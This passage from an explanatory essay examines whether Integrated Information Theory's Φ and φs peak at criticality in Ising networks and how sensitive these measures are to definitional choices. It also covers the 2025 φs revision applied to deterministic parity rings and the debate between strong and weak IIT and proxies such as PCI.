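Their measure was a surrogate derived from IIT 2.0, not IIT 3.0's φ or Φ, and was averaged over 200 random groups of eight channels. For each group, it compares how well linear regression predicts the signals when the channels are kept together and when they are split in two. The method injects no noise into the connections, so the measure reflects the statistics of ordinary activity. Tegmark's reasoning would predict a peak near criticality, but such a peak doesn't establish whether a measure based on perturbations should peak there too.

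*Information dynamics of in silico EEG Brain Waves* (2023) reports a similar result for another variant, Φᴿ, in simulated brain activity. Φᴿ in the excitatory population peaked both at a continuous phase transition and at a "relaxed" one without an exact critical point. If that holds more widely, high integration may not require a network to be tuned to a critical point like J = 1.

Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, used the PyPhi software to calculate IIT 3.0's Φ for 159 Ising networks at 200 temperatures. Each network had five units with random positive connections. Raising the temperature makes the units more random, much as lowering J does.

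Popiel and colleagues found that the variance of Φ over time peaked at the critical temperature of 1.8, as did the magnetic susceptibility. Average Φ did not peak there, although their title could suggest that it did. Like magnetisation, it was high in the ordered regime and fell as the network became disordered. Popiel and colleagues say that Φ can be high below the critical temperature, where it hardly varies, but they describe the critical point as giving the "best" conscious experience because Φ is both large and highly variable there.

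That step needs an argument, since IIT identifies the quantity of consciousness with Φ, not its variance. The variance may also have a simpler explanation. Φ depends on a network's current state, and a network near its transition moves among more varied states than an ordered one, so many state-dependent quantities would fluctuate strongly there. High Φ on the ordered side is also roughly what we would expect from Aguilera's tests, in which both a single update and a uniform prior favoured the ordered side in the larger networks.

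## What this means for Φ as a measure of consciousness

IIT claims that Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and not just something that tends to rise and fall with it. The sensitivity of φ to technical settings suggests a simple argument against that claim:

1. The same network has its highest integrated information at different coupling strengths, depending on how we define the measure.
2. How conscious a system is doesn't depend on how anyone chooses to define a measure.
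3. So either IIT's own principles settle every choice in the definition, or a system has no single Φ that could be identical to its consciousness.

Aguilera's tests support the first premise. For a mechanism covering three-quarters of the infinite one-region network, φ is highest at J = 1 if the outside units run normally, at about J = 1.08 if they stay frozen, and at J = 4/3 if they become noise. These differences do limited damage by themselves, because changing a definition nearly always changes the quantity. Defining kinetic energy with the cube of speed would also give different answers, and that isn't a problem for kinetic energy. The premise matters only for definitions that IIT's principles allow equally, and those principles arguably rule out some of the 2019 variants, such as noise that accumulates over an unlimited time span. Most of the tests also concern φ rather than Φ.

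The second premise is harder to deny. According to IIT, consciousness is a fundamental property of physical systems, like mass or charge. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that only one formula for Φ should then be consistent with the theory's axioms. Someone could reply that there is often no exact fact about how conscious a thing is, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Proponents of IIT can't easily give this reply, because one of the theory's axioms is that every experience is definite.

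### Do the axioms fix the formula?

IIT's developers derive their choices from the idea that a system's causal power must exist for the system itself, not for an outside observer. On this view, criticality is the wrong standard. It isn't part of the axioms, so a measure can meet IIT's aims without peaking at the critical point, J = 1.

The reply works well for the assumed past states. Even Barrett and Mediano, who are critics of the theory, agree with it here. They argue that a uniform prior is the only one possible, because any other would build in an observer's information. They also reject basing the prior on long-run frequencies, since a system's statistics could change as soon as a recording ends. This counts against the stationary prior that Aguilera needed to recover the peak.

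It works less well for the theory as a whole, because IIT has used several formulas. IIT 3.0 measured differences with the earth mover's distance in 2014, IIT 4.0 replaced that distance in 2023, and Mayner and colleagues changed the system-level measure again in 2025. Tanabe (2026) notes in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* that the PyPhi software now has separate settings for the 2023 and 2026 formalisms.

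The three successive formulas for Φ are hard to reconcile with the claim that the axioms determine the formula, although revising a theory is not a fault in itself. The more modest position, that the axioms constrain the formula and researchers are still looking for the right one, seems reasonable, but it makes every current value of Φ provisional. Barrett and colleagues add that even a repaired version would need a proof that no other formula fits the axioms.

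Such a proof exists for one component, IIT 4.0's way of comparing distributions. Mayner and colleagues describe it as the only one with a certain set of properties, which the theory's postulates motivate. How much this settles depends on whether the postulates require those properties or only suggest them.

### The choices in IIT 4.0

IIT 4.0 compares distributions with the intrinsic difference. If a state has probability p in the intact system and q after a cut, its score is p × log₂(p/q). A cut that lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 gives a score of 0.5 "ibits", or intrinsic bits. To find φs, the quantity used to choose among overlapping systems, IIT first identifies the effect state that the system specifies most strongly, then measures how much the cut reduces the probability of that state. It does the same for causes and takes the smaller value.

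The cut is the one with the smallest loss per possible connection severed, so a cut that isolates one unit is no longer chosen just because it severs few connections. IIT then uses the full loss, not the ratio.

| Choice | IIT 4.0 | Closest test from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Intrinsic difference, for one state | Kullback–Leibler: the peak shrinks as the network grows |
| Outside units, for effects | Fixed in their current states | Frozen units: no harm over a single update |
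| Outside units, for causes | Averaged over their possible past states, given the present | No close match |
| The system's own past | Uniform prior | Uniform prior: the cause side peaks far into the ordered phase |
| Choice of cut | Smallest loss per possible connection | No close match |
| Time span | One update, at the grain that maximises φs | τ = 1: the peak is on the ordered side |

A "grain" is a way of grouping small units and short time steps into larger ones. Several of these choices match settings under which the 2019 tests found no peak at J = 1, so it would be surprising if φs peaked there.

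φs for the whole network can't diverge at J = 1. The intrinsic difference multiplies everything by p, the probability of one exact state of all the units. At J = 1, even the most favourable input gives a unit only an 88% chance of taking a particular value, so p for N units is at most 0.88 to the power N. By the definitions, φs must then be below 0.001 for 100 units and below 10⁻⁵¹ for 1,000. The same happens at any other fixed J, at a different rate. The influence of two units on each other shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, so in a large enough network a pair should have a higher φs than the whole. By IIT's rules, the whole network then wouldn't count as a conscious system.

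The nearest published result to a φs for large Ising networks appears to be Tanabe's exact formula for a ring of n units, each of which copies its neighbour with reliability η. With every unit in the same state, and with the 2025 change included, it is

φs = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}

The first term is the loss from the least damaging cut, which severs two of the ring's connections. The second is the limit Mayner and colleagues introduced. At a fixed reliability of 0.9, φs falls from about 0.59 for ten units to about 0.00005 for a hundred. The units have to become more reliable to keep φs high as the ring grows. The best η is 0.77 for two units and 0.94 for ten, and it approaches 1 for very large rings. The highest possible φs approaches one ibit.

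This ring is a kinetic Ising network in which each unit has a single input of strength J and η = 1/(1 + exp(−2J)). It has no critical point at any finite J, because the average always decays to zero. φs still peaks somewhere between randomness and determinism, but the peak's location depends on the number of units, not on a phase transition.

A defender of IIT could answer that the theory wouldn't describe a brain at the level of such tiny, noisy parts. Under IIT, the right grain is whichever one maximises φs, and larger units may be much more reliable. That is a fair answer, but it means we can learn little about φs in a brain from results for individual Ising units until someone works out the right grain.

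### The 2025 revision and the parity ring

Mayner and colleagues changed φs because the 2023 version gave high scores to deterministic systems. One example is a single unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can set it to on or off and see that it keeps that state, but a unit left alone has only one possible state. They argue that it therefore can't make a difference to itself.

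They solve this by capping φs at a system's "intrinsic differentiation", which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the state the system specifies. If that state is certain, the cap is zero. For a unit that keeps its state with probability 0.9, the cap lowers φs from about 0.76 to 0.15. The highest value φs can reach for a single unit is 0.427, at a probability of 0.744.

The revision also changes a published example, a network of six units in the 2023 paper that introduced IIT 4.0. A parameter, K, controls how deterministic the units are. Mayner and colleagues found that the new limit determines φs when K is above about 2.84, which includes the K = 4 used in the original example. The balance they compare to brain criticality doesn't need a critical point, as Tanabe's ring shows.

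The revision makes a far larger difference to the parity rings that Mayeux analysed. Besides the lower bound on Φ, Mayeux proved that these rings are complexes: each has a higher φs than any of its parts and so counts as a conscious system under IIT 4.0. For any ring of at least eight units whose size is not a multiple of three, φs is above 4 for the whole ring and below 4 for every part, in every state. At twenty units, with every unit on, Φ is above 2.6 × 10⁷. The proof assistant Lean checked both theorems.

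However, every unit in the ring is deterministic, so the ring's next state has a probability of 1. Since −log₂ 1 is zero, the 2025 definition gives the ring a φs of zero. The same is true of every part of the ring, because a part's next state is also certain when the units outside it are fixed. This is an inference from the two papers, since Mayeux uses the 2023 definitions and doesn't discuss the revision. The theorems remain true, and the revision doesn't change the sum that defines Φ. But in IIT, Φ is a quantity of consciousness only where there is a complex, and under the 2025 definition there isn't one here, at least among the individual units.

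This example supports the argument from sensitivity much better than anything in the 2019 papers. Both definitions come from IIT's developers, who justify them with the same axioms. One implies that a ring of twenty simple gates is conscious, with a Φ of at least 26 million, and the other implies that it isn't.

A little noise also removes the zero. Suppose each of the twenty units breaks the parity rule one time in a thousand. The limit for the whole ring is then −20 log₂ 0.999, or about 0.029, and any part has a lower limit because it has fewer units. The loss from cutting the whole ring stays above 3.9, so the ring's φs is about 0.029, higher than that of any part. The ring is therefore a complex again, and its Φ is presumably still enormous, since so little noise should barely change its mechanisms. Real devices always have some noise, so the revision may matter less in practice than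 the zero suggests. But it has the awkward implication that a very small amount of noise takes the ring from no consciousness to a great deal.

Describing the perfect ring at a coarser grain could also raise its differentiation. Mayner and colleagues point out that grouping many small-scale states into one large-scale state can create uncertainty about what happens next, which has this effect. Neither paper calculates this for the parity ring.

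### What such small models can show

In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's developers, defends the use of idealised networks. Such networks make a theory's claims concrete enough to check for coherence, and they have repeatedly led IIT's developers to refine the mathematics. The Ising networks and the parity ring are useful in the same way, because they show which parts of the definition determine the result.

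Examples like a ring of gates can't show which definition is right, because nobody can find out whether the ring is conscious. Albantakis accepts this, and holds that we can validate a theory of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report what they feel. Albantakis also thinks lessons from small examples of different architectures can generalise to larger systems. There is some reason to doubt this, because Mayeux warns that designs with very different long-run growth can look nearly the same at the sizes researchers can compute, and in the agent–environment model the dominant system changed as the network grew.

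Albantakis also argues that it is unscientific to add an arbitrary requirement to a theory merely to avoid an uncomfortable implication. Critics of IIT have long objected that a large grid of inactive logic gates would have an unboundedly high Φ, and the 2025 limit avoids this result for perfectly deterministic grids by giving them a φs of zero. The limit probably isn't arbitrary, since Mayner and colleagues offer an independent reason for it. But adding slight noise to the grid may well bring the objection back, as it does for the ring.

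### Whether a brain has a Φ

Φ has a value for all the networks discussed so far, but Barrett and Mediano give three arguments that it has none for most physical systems.

The first concerns IIT 3.0's earth mover's distance, which requires us to define a distance between states. For on/off units we can count how many differ, but for units with many possible values there are several reasonable distances and no principle for choosing between them. IIT 4.0 largely avoids this problem because its intrinsic difference measure compares probabilities and needs no distance between states.

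Another problem is that IIT assumes all of a system's possible states are equally likely beforehand, but no uniform distribution exists for a continuous quantity with no fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

The last problem is that IIT needs the probability of the next state given only the present one, and in many systems the past matters too. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at random, where we record only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now, which we don't record. IIT can't treat all the hidden values as equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them.

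Barrett and colleagues renewed the criticism against IIT 4.0 in 2026, mainly with an argument about memory. The theory searches all grains for the best one, so they argue that a single grain with memory is enough to leave the result undefined, and brains have memory at most of the grains that researchers use. IIT could restrict the search to grains without memory, but that would be another choice that needs a justification from the axioms.

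These problems are separate from the sensitivity that Aguilera and Di Paolo found. Their Ising networks have discrete states, no memory and no smaller parts, so solving the problem of memory would not settle how to treat noise, outside units and time.

### Strong and weak IIT

The argument from sensitivity threatens what Barrett and colleagues call strong IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system. Weak IIT is only the claim that measures of integration help to explain differences in consciousness in particular experiments. It doesn't need a unique formula, so a researcher can choose a time span or a distance measure because it works.

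*Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) reports that one such measure, the Φᴿ already seen in simulated brain activity, also peaks at a phase transition in coupled oscillators. Φᴿ was positive only in the narrow band between complete desynchronisation and near-total synchrony, where the oscillators' overall synchrony varies most over time. It also increased with the time span. Such dependence raises the question of which span is the real one for Φ, whereas anyone using Φᴿ need only state the span.

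The most successful practical measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia the response stays local and uniform, while in conscious people it spreads and varies more. Clinicians have also used PCI to assess patients with brain injuries. Researchers can check PCI against what people report, but they can't do the same for a measure applied to Ising networks.

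Barrett and colleagues insist that PCI is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it. One quantity approximates another only if both are well-defined and the difference between them is bounded, as with Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a rocket's path. No such bound exists for PCI and a brain's Φ, because a brain's Φ isn't well-defined.

They also reject the assumption that a higher Φ simply means more consciousness. Φ describes a single moment, and they suggest combining its average over time with how much the contents of experience vary and how complex those contents are. The variance that Popiel and colleagues found at the critical temperature might then measure how changeable an experience is, rather than how much experience there is.

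Weak IIT has a similar sensitivity problem. Barrett and colleagues note that in simple models, different proxies often move in opposite directions when the same parameter changes. PCI's success with patients is therefore little reason to trust another proxy, and even less reason to accept a particular formula for Φ.
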